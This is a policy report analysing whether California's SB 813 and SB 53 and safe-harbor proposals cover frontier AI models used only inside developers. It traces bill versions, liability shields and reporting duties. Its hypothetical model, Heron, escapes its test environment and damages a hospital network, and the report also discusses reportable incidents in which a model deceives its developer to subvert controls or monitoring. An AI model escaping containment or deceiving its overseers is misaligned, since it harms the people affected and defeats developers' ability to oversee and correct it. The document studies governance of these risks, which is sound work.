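# Whether AI certification and safe-harbor laws cover frontier models used only inside the developer

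## Internal use, release, and what a safe harbor protects

AI certification and safe-harbor laws offer AI developers some legal protection, or an official mark of approval, in return for letting outsiders check their systems. A *safe harbor* shields a party from some liability or penalty if it meets stated conditions. Legislators in California and elsewhere have proposed such laws for *frontier models*, the most powerful general-purpose models. California and New York law define these as models trained using more than 10^26 computing operations.

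A developer's staff may write code and do research with a new model for weeks or months before any customer sees it, and some models never reach customers. Whether a law covers this internal use depends on its wording, and drafters have tended to write with product launches in mind. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) trace this habit to ordinary product regulation, which assumes that risk comes from outside use and that duties begin when a product enters the market.

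### From checkpoint to release

A developer first trains a model on a very large body of data, then trains it further to shape its behavior. Along the way it saves copies, called *checkpoints*, of the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview calls these copies "snapshots" and also describes a "helpful only" version of the model with no safeguards. The company therefore holds several versions of what the public thinks of as one model, and some are more dangerous than the version that eventually goes on sale.

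*Internal use* (or internal deployment) begins when staff start using one of those files for work inside the company. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development, when a tool exists but is not yet used for any job. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure as internal uses. For such work, a developer often gives the model permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as write access to experimental code or the ability to launch training runs.

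Release can also come in steps, and Mythos Preview went through most of them. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use the model widely, to get some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. Staff began using an early version on February 24, 2026. The public heard of the model six weeks later, on April 7, when Anthropic offered it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity and declined to make it generally available. General customers got a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on June 9, fifteen weeks after staff first had Mythos Preview. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable 5 came with safeguards that hand certain cybersecurity, biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model.

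It is hard to tell how typical that gap is. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reports that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini were each kept internal for months before release. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, give roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4 but think the period has shortened since. They give three weeks for GPT-5, but that counts only the time an outside evaluator had access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. Nearly all of this evidence comes from what companies chose to disclose.

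Some models have no release date. In August 2026, Anthropic's risk report described an unreleased "Model 2" that showed a "noticeable improvement" on many internal tasks. Staff were using it heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation, and the company had no plans to release it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it trains and evaluates without intending to release them.

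Developers have other reasons to keep a model internal. Testing takes time. A model may also be too dangerous to sell, which was Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos Preview after the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Delaney and colleagues expect companies to grow reluctant to release models that speed up AI research, since rivals would benefit too. A year earlier, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues predicted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that a growing number of advanced systems would stay internal, possibly for as long as they are in use.

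By late 2026, people inside and outside Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources, who said that both companies held models far more powerful than their public ones. Some of the supporting facts are public. An unreleased version of Claude helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, and Mills also attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

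### What the law can offer in return

Suppose a criminal uses a company's chatbot to break into a hospital's network, and the hospital sues the company. A legislature can protect the company in several ways, some much stronger than others.

*Immunity* ends a lawsuit early, however careless the company was. For example, Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects websites from suits over what their users post. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on AI and culpability, notes that lawyers still dispute whether Section 230 covers generative AI, because Congress wrote it for companies that host other people's content.

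*Preemption* means that federal law displaces state law, including the duties and legal claims a state has created. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device barred injured patients from bringing certain state-law claims about its safety. Preemption may be the most valuable relief available to a developer that fifty state legislatures could regulate.

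An *affirmative defense* lets the company win even if the hospital proves its case, as long as the company proves some further fact. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses such a defense against data-breach suits if they show that their cybersecurity program reasonably conformed to a recognized standard.

With a *rebuttable presumption*, the court assumes a fact, such as reasonable care, until the other side proves otherwise. The other side can still win, but its case is harder to make. *California Senate Bill SB813*, from the bill tracker Legiplex, describes a similar presumption for certified models in an early version of the bill.

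The weakest protection in court is a rule that only admits an audit as evidence. The company can show the jury a favorable audit report, and the jury decides how much weight to give it. In practice, the distinction between evidence and presumption can be unclear. *Operational Agency* describes a developer's documented adherence to industry standards as not dispositive, but says it creates a strong presumption of reasonableness.

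Under *deemed compliance*, a company that satisfies one set of rules counts as having satisfied another. This concerns regulators more than plaintiffs. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) describes an example in SB 53, California's frontier AI law. If the state accepts a federal incident-reporting standard as equivalent, a developer can meet California's reporting rule by following the federal one.

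A safe harbor can take almost any of these forms, as long as the protection is conditional. The glossary of *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) models safe harbors on regimes that reduce a firm's penalty or grant it immunity if it finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and fixes it, with exceptions for certain serious or bad-faith cases.

### Bargains and duties

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes the fullest argument for a voluntary bargain. Government would authorize several competing private bodies. A developer could opt in to oversight by one of them, which would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In exchange, the developer would be protected from *tort* suits (civil claims for injury or loss) over its customers' misuse of its models. The protection would not cover civil-rights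 or consumer-protection claims unless legislators extended it to them.

Ball wants oversight to apply to the whole company and cover all of its models, "whether for internal or public deployment." But a shield against suits over customer misuse doesn't protect the developer when a model has no customers. If an internal agent escapes and damages a hospital's network, the hospital's complaint concerns the developer's own conduct. A company with large sales might still accept the trade, because protection for its products would be worth opening everything else to oversight, but a company that keeps its best model inside and sells little would have almost no reason to sign up.

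Stix and colleagues suggest instead that companies that are open about their internal systems could receive access to energy resources or government help with security. These benefits would be valuable even if a company never put the model on sale.

A compulsory law doesn't need to offer developers a benefit for complying. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, according to Singer and Phillips-Robins. California's SB 813, by contrast, sets up what Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls a "voluntary flexible framework" for outside assessment. A developer that declines to take part loses only the benefit offered. Unless the terms forbid it, a developer can also submit its public product for certification and leave out its stronger internal model.

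### Five questions and one invented model

Whether any particular law reaches a model inside the company comes down to five questions.

1. *Which models are covered?* A computing threshold can catch a model that no outsider has seen. It does not settle how to treat checkpoints, or a helpful-only variant of a model already on sale. Ball doubts that "the model" is a workable unit at all, since developers update weights almost weekly.
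2. *Which act triggers the duty or protection?* Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 American and European legal texts and found that, in most, one could read "deploy" more broadly than public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper, who compared four frameworks as of January 2026, are less reassured. Even where a text names internal use, they point out, it may turn on a word such as "extensively" that nobody has defined. A broad reading that a court might accept some day is weak protection if the developer acts on the narrow one in the meantime.
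3. *Which legal claims does the protection answer?* A customer's misuse, an injury that the developer's own agent causes and a regulator's fine are separate matters, and a shield against one may leave the others untouched.
4. *What may the overseer see, and when?* Charnock and colleagues would have developers disclose, among other things, how long internal models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Direct access can turn up more than a written summary. They cite David Rein of the evaluation group METR, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. Timing matters as much, because a regulator with a power to request weights or data still has to know that there is a model to ask about.
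5. *What happens if the developer refuses?* It may lose a certificate, pay a fine or face a court order. It may also face nothing.

The laws differ most in what triggers their requirements. Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron in December. Staff start using it on January 1 to write training code and generate data for its successor, and customers get access on July 1. One law requires a public report when a developer makes a new model available to outsiders. Another requires a risk assessment before extensive internal use, and then a summary to the state every three months.

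| Date | Law triggered by release | Law triggered by use |
|---|---|---|
| December, training ends | No duty | Developer assesses the risks of internal use |
| January 1, staff start work with Heron | No duty | The three-month clock starts |
| April 1 | No duty | First summary goes to the state |
| July 1, customers get Heron | Developer publishes its report | Second summary goes to the state |
| If the developer cancels the release | No report at all | Summaries continue while use continues |

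Under the release law, the first document appears after Heron has spent six months helping to build the next model. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of external deployment because choices made inside the company shape what the public gets later. If the developer had given Heron to a few partners in April, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, the release law would probably have applied from then, because most such laws count sharing with any third party. SB 53 contains both triggers, requiring a report for each new release and a separate, periodic assessment of internal use.

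The same dates affect the developer's protection from lawsuits. Suppose Heron escapes its test environment in March and damages the hospital's network. If the safe harbor begins only at release, the developer is not yet protected, and the hospital can bring an ordinary negligence claim. If the safe harbor begins with internal use, inspectors may have seen Heron in January and might have caught the problem. But the developer may then have a certificate it can use as a defense against the hospital, provided the safe harbor covers the developer's own conduct. Starting the safe harbor at internal use therefore brings earlier oversight but can weaken an injured outsider's claim.

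## California SB 813: from certification with legal protection to voluntary audits

As Sen. Jerry McNerney proposed it in March 2025, California's SB 813 would have let a developer whose model held a private certificate defeat most injury lawsuits over that model. The act that Gov. Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 (Chapter 179 of that year's statutes) contains no such protection. It sets up a system of voluntary audits by state-approved assessors, and in court an audit counts as one piece of evidence among others.

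CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces every version of the bill, along with the votes and committee analyses. SB 813 was originally about how long occupational therapists must keep client records, but McNerney replaced the entire text on March 26, 2025. Later amendments kept changing who would do the checking and what a developer would get in return.

| Version | Who checks the AI | What the check earns in court |
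|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Private certifiers that the attorney general designates | A complete defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | The same certifiers | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 5, 2026 | Private assessors that a new state commission designates | Nothing |
| June 16, 2026 | Auditors and assessors, using the commission's standards | Nothing at first; from July 2, an audit is relevant evidence |
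| September 9, 2026 (enacted) | Private assessors that the Government Operations Agency designates | An audit is relevant evidence |

### The 2025 bargain

Under the 2025 texts, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers, called *multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (MROs), for three-year terms. Each applicant would have had to submit a plan for auditing developers, which the attorney general could evaluate but not change. An MRO would have certified AI models and applications, and withdrawn the certificate from any that stopped meeting its requirements.

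Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become an MRO itself. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), Fathom thought only a handful of bodies, including itself, had the expertise to qualify.

The March text applied to suits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application. It made certification "an affirmative defense to liability," so a defendant only had to prove that the model's certificate was in force "at the time of the plaintiff's injuries." The committee's staff described the result as "near total immunity." The defense protected any defendant, including a business that had bought the model. In the staff's example, a company puts certified self-driving software on public roads after noticing serious safety problems, and a pedestrian dies. The family could not win a suit against the company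 or the developer unless it could show intentional misconduct.

McNerney agreed to a weaker version, and the committee approved the bill 10–0 on April 29. The May text created "a rebuttable presumption that the developer exercised reasonable care," again only if the model was certified when the plaintiff was injured. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary" to it. Businesses that merely used a certified model lost their protection.

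Both texts protected developers more broadly than Ball's proposal, which would have shielded them only from suits over their customers' misuse. Protection under SB 813 depended on what had caused the injury, regardless of who was running the model, so in principle a developer's own use of a certified model could qualify.

### Certifying a model that no customer has seen

The 2025 text of the bill defined an AI model as any engineered or machine-based system that can infer from its input how to generate outputs that influence physical or virtual environments. The definition did not require release or set a computing threshold. A frontier model that only employees use fits it, and a single checkpoint probably does too once somebody runs it. The text defined an "application" as software that uses such models for tasks that typically require human intelligence, which describes an internal coding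 agent well.

An MRO could also have started work before launch, because its plan had to cover "predeployment and postdeployment best practices." For example, the certification clause would not have stopped an MRO from certifying the invented model Heron in January, when staff start using it, even though customers don't get it until July.

Each plan also had to explain how the MRO would address a list of high-impact risks, including "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration." Exfiltration usually means that someone, or the model itself, copies the model's weights out of the developer's control. Both dangers exist from the first day of internal use, and no other version of SB 813 was so specific about them. But the duty fell on the MRO, which only had to describe its approach. An MRO could have argued that testing finished products shortly before launch was enough.

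The bill gave MROs no right to see weights, logs or checkpoints. An MRO's plan had to include "an approach to ensuring disclosure by developers" of the risks they had detected, their incident reports and their efforts to reduce risk. Presumably an MRO would have written access terms into its contracts and refused to certify a developer that rejected them. That would have given it some leverage over a company that wanted a certificate, but little over a model that the company never submitted. The plan also had to provide for whistleblower protection at certified developers, and whistleblowers might have told the MRO about models it had not seen.

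The May amendments probably made it easier to leave internal models out. In the March text, MROs certified developers' "exercise of heightened care," but the legal defense depended on certification of the model. The committee's staff could not tell whether the certificate applied to the company or the model, and McNerney chose the model. A company-wide certificate might have given the MRO reason to look at everything the company ran, not just the model being certified. Each MRO would also have set its own technical thresholds for when an update needed a new certificate, so two MROs could have disagreed about whether a certificate for one checkpoint covered the next.

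### The hospital's claim under the May 2025 text

Suppose again that Heron escapes its test environment in March and damages a hospital's network. Patients harmed during the outage would have personal injury claims, and the hospital would have a property claim for ruined equipment. The presumption applied to both. Lost revenue and the cost of dealing with stolen patient records may not have counted as property damage. The bill did not cover regulators' penalties.

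The certificate had to be in place when the injury happened. A developer that waited until the July release to seek one would have had no protection for an injury in March. For anyone who wants early oversight, this was probably the best feature of the 2025 texts, because it rewarded developers for bringing in an MRO before anything went wrong.

The definition of a developer is a bigger problem. It covered a person who develops a model or application "that is deployed in the state," but neither 2025 text defined "deployed." On a narrow reading, Heron is not deployed until July, so its maker gets no presumption in March even if it has a certificate. On a broad reading, staff in California deployed it on January 1. A court might also have decided that a company with any product on the market is a developer for all its models.

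The March text had avoided this problem because its defense did not mention developers. McNerney introduced the undefined word when he narrowed the protection to suits against a developer. The company would have argued for the broad reading here to get the protection, but it would want the narrow one under a law that attaches duties to deployment.

If the court accepted the certificate, the hospital could still bring contrary evidence, and the bill did not require much. But that evidence may be harder to find for an internal model than for a public product, which outsiders can test and whose faults they can document. Nearly all the information about an internal model is in the developer's own logs and messages, which the hospital would have to obtain through the lawsuit. If those records showed that engineers had ignored warnings about the test environment, the hospital could probably have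 rebutted the presumption. The presumption would not have helped the developer against strict liability, which applies however careful the defendant was.

### The fight over the shield, and its removal

Supporters thought legal protection would encourage developers to join a system of heightened care. The bill's findings called legal safeguards "effective means to incentivize responsible AI development." A group of academics and civil society experts wrote that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and needs more creative forms of governance. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed only Fathom and 21 individuals in support.

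The committee's staff thought that legal protection would weaken developers' incentive to be careful. Negligence law makes a careless company pay for foreseeable harm, which gives it a reason to test and monitor its products. A certified developer would have had little financial reason to do more than the certificate required. MROs competing for clients would be tempted to lower their standards. Businesses that used a certified model would have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might later make their conduct look intentional. The staff liked the idea of independent experts checking developers, and suggested that the trust a certificate creates might be enough of a reward without legal protection.

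The Consumer Attorneys of California argued that courts could already consider a good standard when deciding whether a company had been careful. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity asked McNerney to remove the legal protection. If an armed AI drone accidentally brought down a passenger plane, they said, its developer would owe nothing as long as the system had a certificate.

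These objections seem stronger for internal models. The maker of a product worries about losing customers as well as about lawsuits. When a model has no customers, the developer's caution depends more on the threat of a lawsuit, so weakening that threat does more harm.

Industry groups also opposed the bill, but for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to undefined terms such as "heightened care" and doubted that the attorney general's office had the necessary technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted the state to build on established standards bodies. In the letters the committee quoted, neither group defended the legal protection that some of its members would have received.

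The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill on May 23, 2025, and it did not move again until January 2026. The committee's staff had warned that the presumption might bring more cases to court and make them more complex, and that each full court day costs about $10,500 in staff time. This prediction is slightly odd because the presumption favored defendants.

McNerney then removed the presumption in amendments dated January 5, 2026. None of the official analyses gives his reason, but the most likely one is that it had attracted more opposition than support. The official list of January 23 still had the Consumer Attorneys and the three other groups as opponents, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation had joined them. By July 1, none of the five was on the list.

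### Wider wording, but no reward

The January text replaced MROs with *independent verification organizations* (IVOs), which an eight-member state commission would designate. Fathom compared IVOs to the bodies that set accounting rules and green-building standards.

This version came closest to covering internal use in its definitions. It defined a "deployer" as anyone who "implements, integrates, or makes operational" a model in California, including anyone who makes it available to others. A company whose staff start work with Heron has made it operational, so the company would have been a deployer from January 1 even without offering Heron to outsiders. An IVO's plan had to cover the care that deployers take and ensure that they disclosed both risks detected before verification and risks from later fine-tuning.

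Other changes in the same text had the opposite effect. The plans no longer had to address autonomy and exfiltration by name, only "risks specific to the expertise of the verifying IVO." The only express right of access let commission members see the information that aspiring IVOs had submitted with their applications. With the presumption gone, a developer had little reason to submit an internal model. TechNet complained that the framework "lacks clear incentives."

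Fathom's later argument for the bill was that companies that earned verification would gain a market advantage over their competitors. This makes sense for a product, but a model used only inside the developer has no customers to attract. The developer might still want verification to improve its reputation with investors or regulators, but that is a weaker motive.

The Senate passed the bill 31–7 on January 27, and in June McNerney rewrote it again. As the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described it, the commission would now write two tiers of standards. Minimum compliance standards would test whether an AI system or model met California law, and advanced safety standards would test whether it went substantially beyond that. The advanced standards had to address "reasonably foreseeable risks arising from the development" of a model, risks from its deployment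 and use, and whether the developer followed its own internal safety rules. The commission could have written a standard for internal use under that mandate.

Staff of the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected SB 813 to create ongoing costs in the tens of millions of dollars. The California Department of Technology worried that the new standards would compete with the state's work under SB 53, and the Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could master every sector. On August 24, McNerney dropped the commission and both tiers of standards and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the amended bill 67–6 on August 30, and the Senate agreed to the changes 37–0.

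### An audit as evidence

GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the bill as signed. Section 8898.4(b) applies to lawsuits "alleging that a defendant's development, modification, or use" of an AI system or model caused harm. The court may consider an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter" as "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

That list does not include deployment. A developer that trains Heron is developing it, and one that runs it for its own research is using it, so the clause covers the hospital's suit whether or not Heron was released. The enacted text is clearer on this point than the May 2025 presumption, though what it offers is much weaker.

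The clause gives weight to an audit having taken place, whatever the auditor found. A 2025 certificate meant that the model had met the MRO's requirements, but an audit under the enacted text may have gone badly. Nothing in the clause limits use of the audit to the defendant, so the hospital could point to warnings in the auditor's report that the developer had ignored. A developer that expects bad findings therefore has some reason not to commission an audit of its internal systems.

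The clause also does not require the audit to cover the model at issue in the suit. The July version referred to an audit "performed on the system or model," but the August 24 amendments removed "on the system or model." A developer sued over an internal model could now offer an audit of its public model or of its general safety procedures, though a jury might give that audit little weight.

It is also unclear which standards count. The act contains none, and since August it has not required the agency to write any. The agency must "identify and consider existing standards" when it sets criteria for IVOs, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. It is uncertain whether either step is enough to make a standard "identified" for use in court. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group and the only opponent on the final official list, objected to this vagueness and warned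 that voluntary audits might become a "de facto expectation." Under the act, failing to meet a standard does not create liability on its own, which partly addresses that worry, but a plaintiff could still cite the missing audit alongside other evidence of carelessness.

The final clause is close to what the Consumer Attorneys described in 2025 as existing practice. Suppose an outside body had checked and approved Heron in February, a month before the escape. Under the March 2025 text, the hospital's claim would fail unless the hospital could prove intentional misconduct. Under the May text, if the company counted as a developer, it would have a presumption in its favor, and the hospital would have to produce contrary evidence. Under the enacted text, the jury would hear about the audit and decide for itself whether the company had been careful.

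### What an auditor or IVO can examine

The act distinguishes a compliance audit from an assessment of the model itself. A "covered AI audit" examines the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company needs around its AI to comply with state law. An IVO is an auditor that the agency has recognized for its expertise in assessing AI risks. Anthropic made the same distinction in its letter supporting the bill, saying that audits look at internal controls, while IVOs can "technically assess advanced AI models themselves."

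A covered audit can therefore examine only safeguards connected to a duty under the state's other laws, not those a company adopts purely by choice. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use, so an auditor could check the controls a company has set up to do that. If the legislature repealed that duty, a covered audit could examine much less inside the company.

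The definition of a covered audit changed in the last week. On August 24, a covered audit tested whether the AI system or model itself met minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements under state law. Two days later, McNerney changed the focus to the company's controls. The newer wording suits internal use in one respect, because permission limits, monitoring and security are all internal controls. But an auditor could complete such an audit by reading policies and interviewing staff, without running the model.

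IVOs might be able to assess models used only inside the developer, although one phrase in the criteria for choosing IVOs has caused some doubt. The agency must consider whether an applicant has certain abilities "with respect to an AI system or model in operation." In ordinary speech, a model is in operation whenever somebody runs it, so Heron would qualify from January 1. The act also refers to a company that "develops, deploys, or operates" AI, which supports this reading because it suggests that operating is different from deploying. The phrase less clearly covers a checkpoint stored unused on a disk or a model still in training.

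The phrase describes what an IVO must be good at but does not limit what it may examine, so a developer can hire one to study an unfinished checkpoint. The risk is that the agency will base its criteria on finished products and approve assessors with little experience of models at earlier stages. Until August 24, the same list of abilities also included identifying risks that arise from a model's development. McNerney's amendments removed that ability from the list.

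Access is the larger gap. The act does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit as a condition of developing, deploying or operating AI. It also gives IVOs no right of access to weights, internal logs or staff, so an IVO's access depends on its contract. An Assembly staff analysis of the final bill said that auditors need "expertise, independence, access, and standards" to do meaningful work. The act has no provisions on access, though it has detailed ones on expertise and independence. For example, an IVO may charge the company it assesses a market rate, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

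The state would not learn much about internal models from the IVOs either. Under the 2025 texts, an MRO's annual report had to include aggregated information on the capabilities of AI models and the results of certification. An IVO's annual report covers its own methods, governance and funding, and any changes to its application. An IVO could assess an alarming internal model and comply with the reporting rule without mentioning the model. Anthropic called the act a "simple but important step" and wrote that more work remained to make safeguards and independent evaluation compulsory.

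### AB 1405 and the calendar

A companion law, AB 1405 (Chapter 178) by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates the auditors. Between June and August 2026, SB 813 contained a condition that it would take effect only if the legislature also enacted AB 1405. The August amendments removed that condition, but Newsom signed both bills on the same day.

In August 2025, the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported that running the program the bill proposed would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The bill stalled in committee eleven days after the committee's hearing, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.

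CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the version that passed. The Government Operations Agency must open a public registry of AI auditors by January 1, 2029, and from that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. An auditor may not seek or accept a job with the audited company while taking part in the audit. An earlier draft extended that ban for 12 months after the audit.

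After the audit, the auditor gives the company a report with a signed statement that the audit followed the law. The legislature's digest of AB 1405 lists many duties for auditors and none for the companies they audit, so the law probably does not give auditors the right of access that SB 813 lacks.

Both laws will take time to have any effect. SB 813 comes into force on January 1, 2027, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, but the agency has until January 1, 2028, to publish its criteria for IVOs, and the act sets no date for approving the first one. A model like Heron could be used only inside the company and retired before California designates its first IVO. Companies can already hire outside testers, as CIO Dive points out, and until 2029 those testers can sell covered audits without registering.

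## California SB 53: duties on internal use with no protection in return

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is mandatory, unlike SB 813. Governor Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Several of its clauses apply to a frontier model as soon as the developer's staff start using it, and some apply earlier, but the developer gets no protection from lawsuits in exchange.

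The act sets hardly any safety standards of its own and mostly holds large developers to rules they write themselves. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls this "a very light-touch approach." Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill by the same author, Sen. Scott Wiener, in 2024. To address opponents' concerns about SB 53, Wiener dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, exempted risk assessments of internal models from public disclosure, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

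### Clauses that apply before release

The table shows how the main duties would apply to Heron, the invented model that staff start using on January 1 and customers get on July 1.

| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | Does it cover Heron before July? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Having a frontier model | Yes |
| Summaries to the state | Large frontier developers | An assessment of risk from internal use | Yes, if the developer has made an assessment |
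| Incident reports | All frontier developers | A critical safety incident | Yes |
| No misleading statements | All frontier developers | A statement about catastrophic risk | Yes |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | Giving a third party access | No |

Most of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk." *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's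 control. Because the definition covers storage and use as well as deployment, a model can pose a catastrophic risk without being deployed, for example if it is stored where a thief could copy it.

A large developer's framework must describe its approach to ten subjects, and three of them expressly concern models inside the company:

- Item 4 is the review of risk assessments and safeguards when the company decides to release a model "or use it extensively internally."
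- Item 7 is the security of unreleased model weights against theft or tampering, including by insiders.
- Item 10 is catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

The developer must comply with whatever it writes in its framework. Suppose the framework promises that a review board will approve any internal agent that can launch training runs, and staff skip the board for Heron. The state can seek a penalty even if no harm results. But the act requires only a description of the company's approach, so a developer can keep its obligations under the framework light by promising little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California makes at the start of implementation.

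The act also requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default. It requires no other routine report about internal models.

A developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's reporting form must cover whether the incident was "associated with internal use of a frontier model," so the legislature evidently expected some reports about unreleased models.

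The definition of an incident is narrow, however. Suppose Heron escapes its test environment and takes down the hospital's network. If a patient is hurt, the developer must report it, because losing control of a frontier model counts as an incident when it causes bodily injury. If the escape only ruins equipment and exposes records, the developer probably doesn't have to report it unless the losses pass $1 billion. The committee's staff noted that Wiener had narrowed some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm.

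One kind of reportable incident requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit the behavior and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This suits internal use because the deceived party is the developer. But an agent that escapes through a gap in the network without hiding anything may not have deceived anyone. The developer is also the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

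The ban on misleading statements also covers internal models. A company may not falsely state that the systems its staff use pose no catastrophic risk, but it can comply with the ban by making no statement about that risk.

### The revenue test

The framework and the summaries, which cover internal use most extensively, apply only to *large* frontier developers. These are companies whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Wiener raised the threshold from $100 million.

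A revenue test is poorly suited to finding companies with dangerous internal models. A lab could raise billions of dollars from investors, train a model above the computing threshold and sell nothing. Money from investors isn't revenue, so the lab would need neither a framework nor summaries unless a parent company or other affiliate brought it over the limit. It would still have to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, which reproduces the whole act, names only large frontier developers. The act is therefore weakest against a company that uses all its models only internally.

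The penalty is modest for large developers. The maximum of $1 million for one violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company above the revenue threshold, though several violations could cost more.

### What the developer can leave until release

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a frontier model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. A company's own staff are not a third party, so even heavy internal use is not deployment. The definition also excludes giving a third party access mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so the developer can give Heron to an outside tester in February without triggering the release rules.

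Deployment triggers the *transparency report*, which the developer must publish before or at the same time as the release. Every frontier developer must include basic facts in the report, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

A limited release counts too. If Heron's maker gives it to a group of banks in April to find flaws in their own software, the company might argue that the banks are evaluating the model. The outcome would depend on the "primary purpose" of the access, and the act does not explain how to establish that. The argument would be hard to make if the banks mostly used the model to fix their own systems.

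Even a report published on time can give the public an outdated picture. It doesn't have to mention the successor that Heron helped build, and it may not have to describe a staff-only version of Heron without safeguards. The developer's own framework sets out how the company decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

### How much the state learns from a summary

The clause on internal use requires the developer to summarize "any assessment" but doesn't itself require an assessment. That duty comes indirectly, because the framework must describe how the company assesses risk from internal use, and the company must follow its framework. A developer might promise to assess only models that reach certain capability thresholds. If it decides that Heron falls below them, it may have nothing to summarize. A framework with no process for internal use would violate the act, but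 one with a minimal process might not.

The developer can also replace the three-month interval with "another reasonable schedule" if it tells the Office of Emergency Services in writing. The act does not require the office to approve the schedule. If Heron's developer chose to report every December, the state would first receive a summary covering the model eleven months after staff began using it and five months after customers did. The attorney general could argue that a yearly schedule is unreasonable when models change this fast, which seems fair, but would have to bring a case to do so.

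The word "extensively" appears only in item 4, which covers the review before a company decides to use a model widely. Five researchers trying Heron for an afternoon would presumably not count as extensive use. It is less clear whether the same five researchers launching 10,000 copies of Heron to work for a week without supervision would count, because the act doesn't specify whether to count people, copies or permissions. A developer could use that ambiguity to delay its review, but not to avoid item 10 or the summaries, since both refer simply to "internal use."

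These summaries are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services must limit access to staff with "a specific need to know." Some secrecy is reasonable because a detailed account of how an internal model evades monitoring could help an attacker. But the act restricts the summaries more than it restricts developers' incident reports. The office must review those reports, may pass them to the legislature, the governor or federal agencies, and must publish anonymized totals every year. The act does not expressly require the office to review the summaries or expressly allow it to pass them on, and it does not require the office to publish anything about them.

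The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the filings could become a formality, with companies sending quarterly summaries even when nothing has changed. The flexible schedule partly addresses this concern. The foundation's more serious concern is that the summaries achieve little unless the office analyzes them and shares its findings in a way that improves regulators' understanding.

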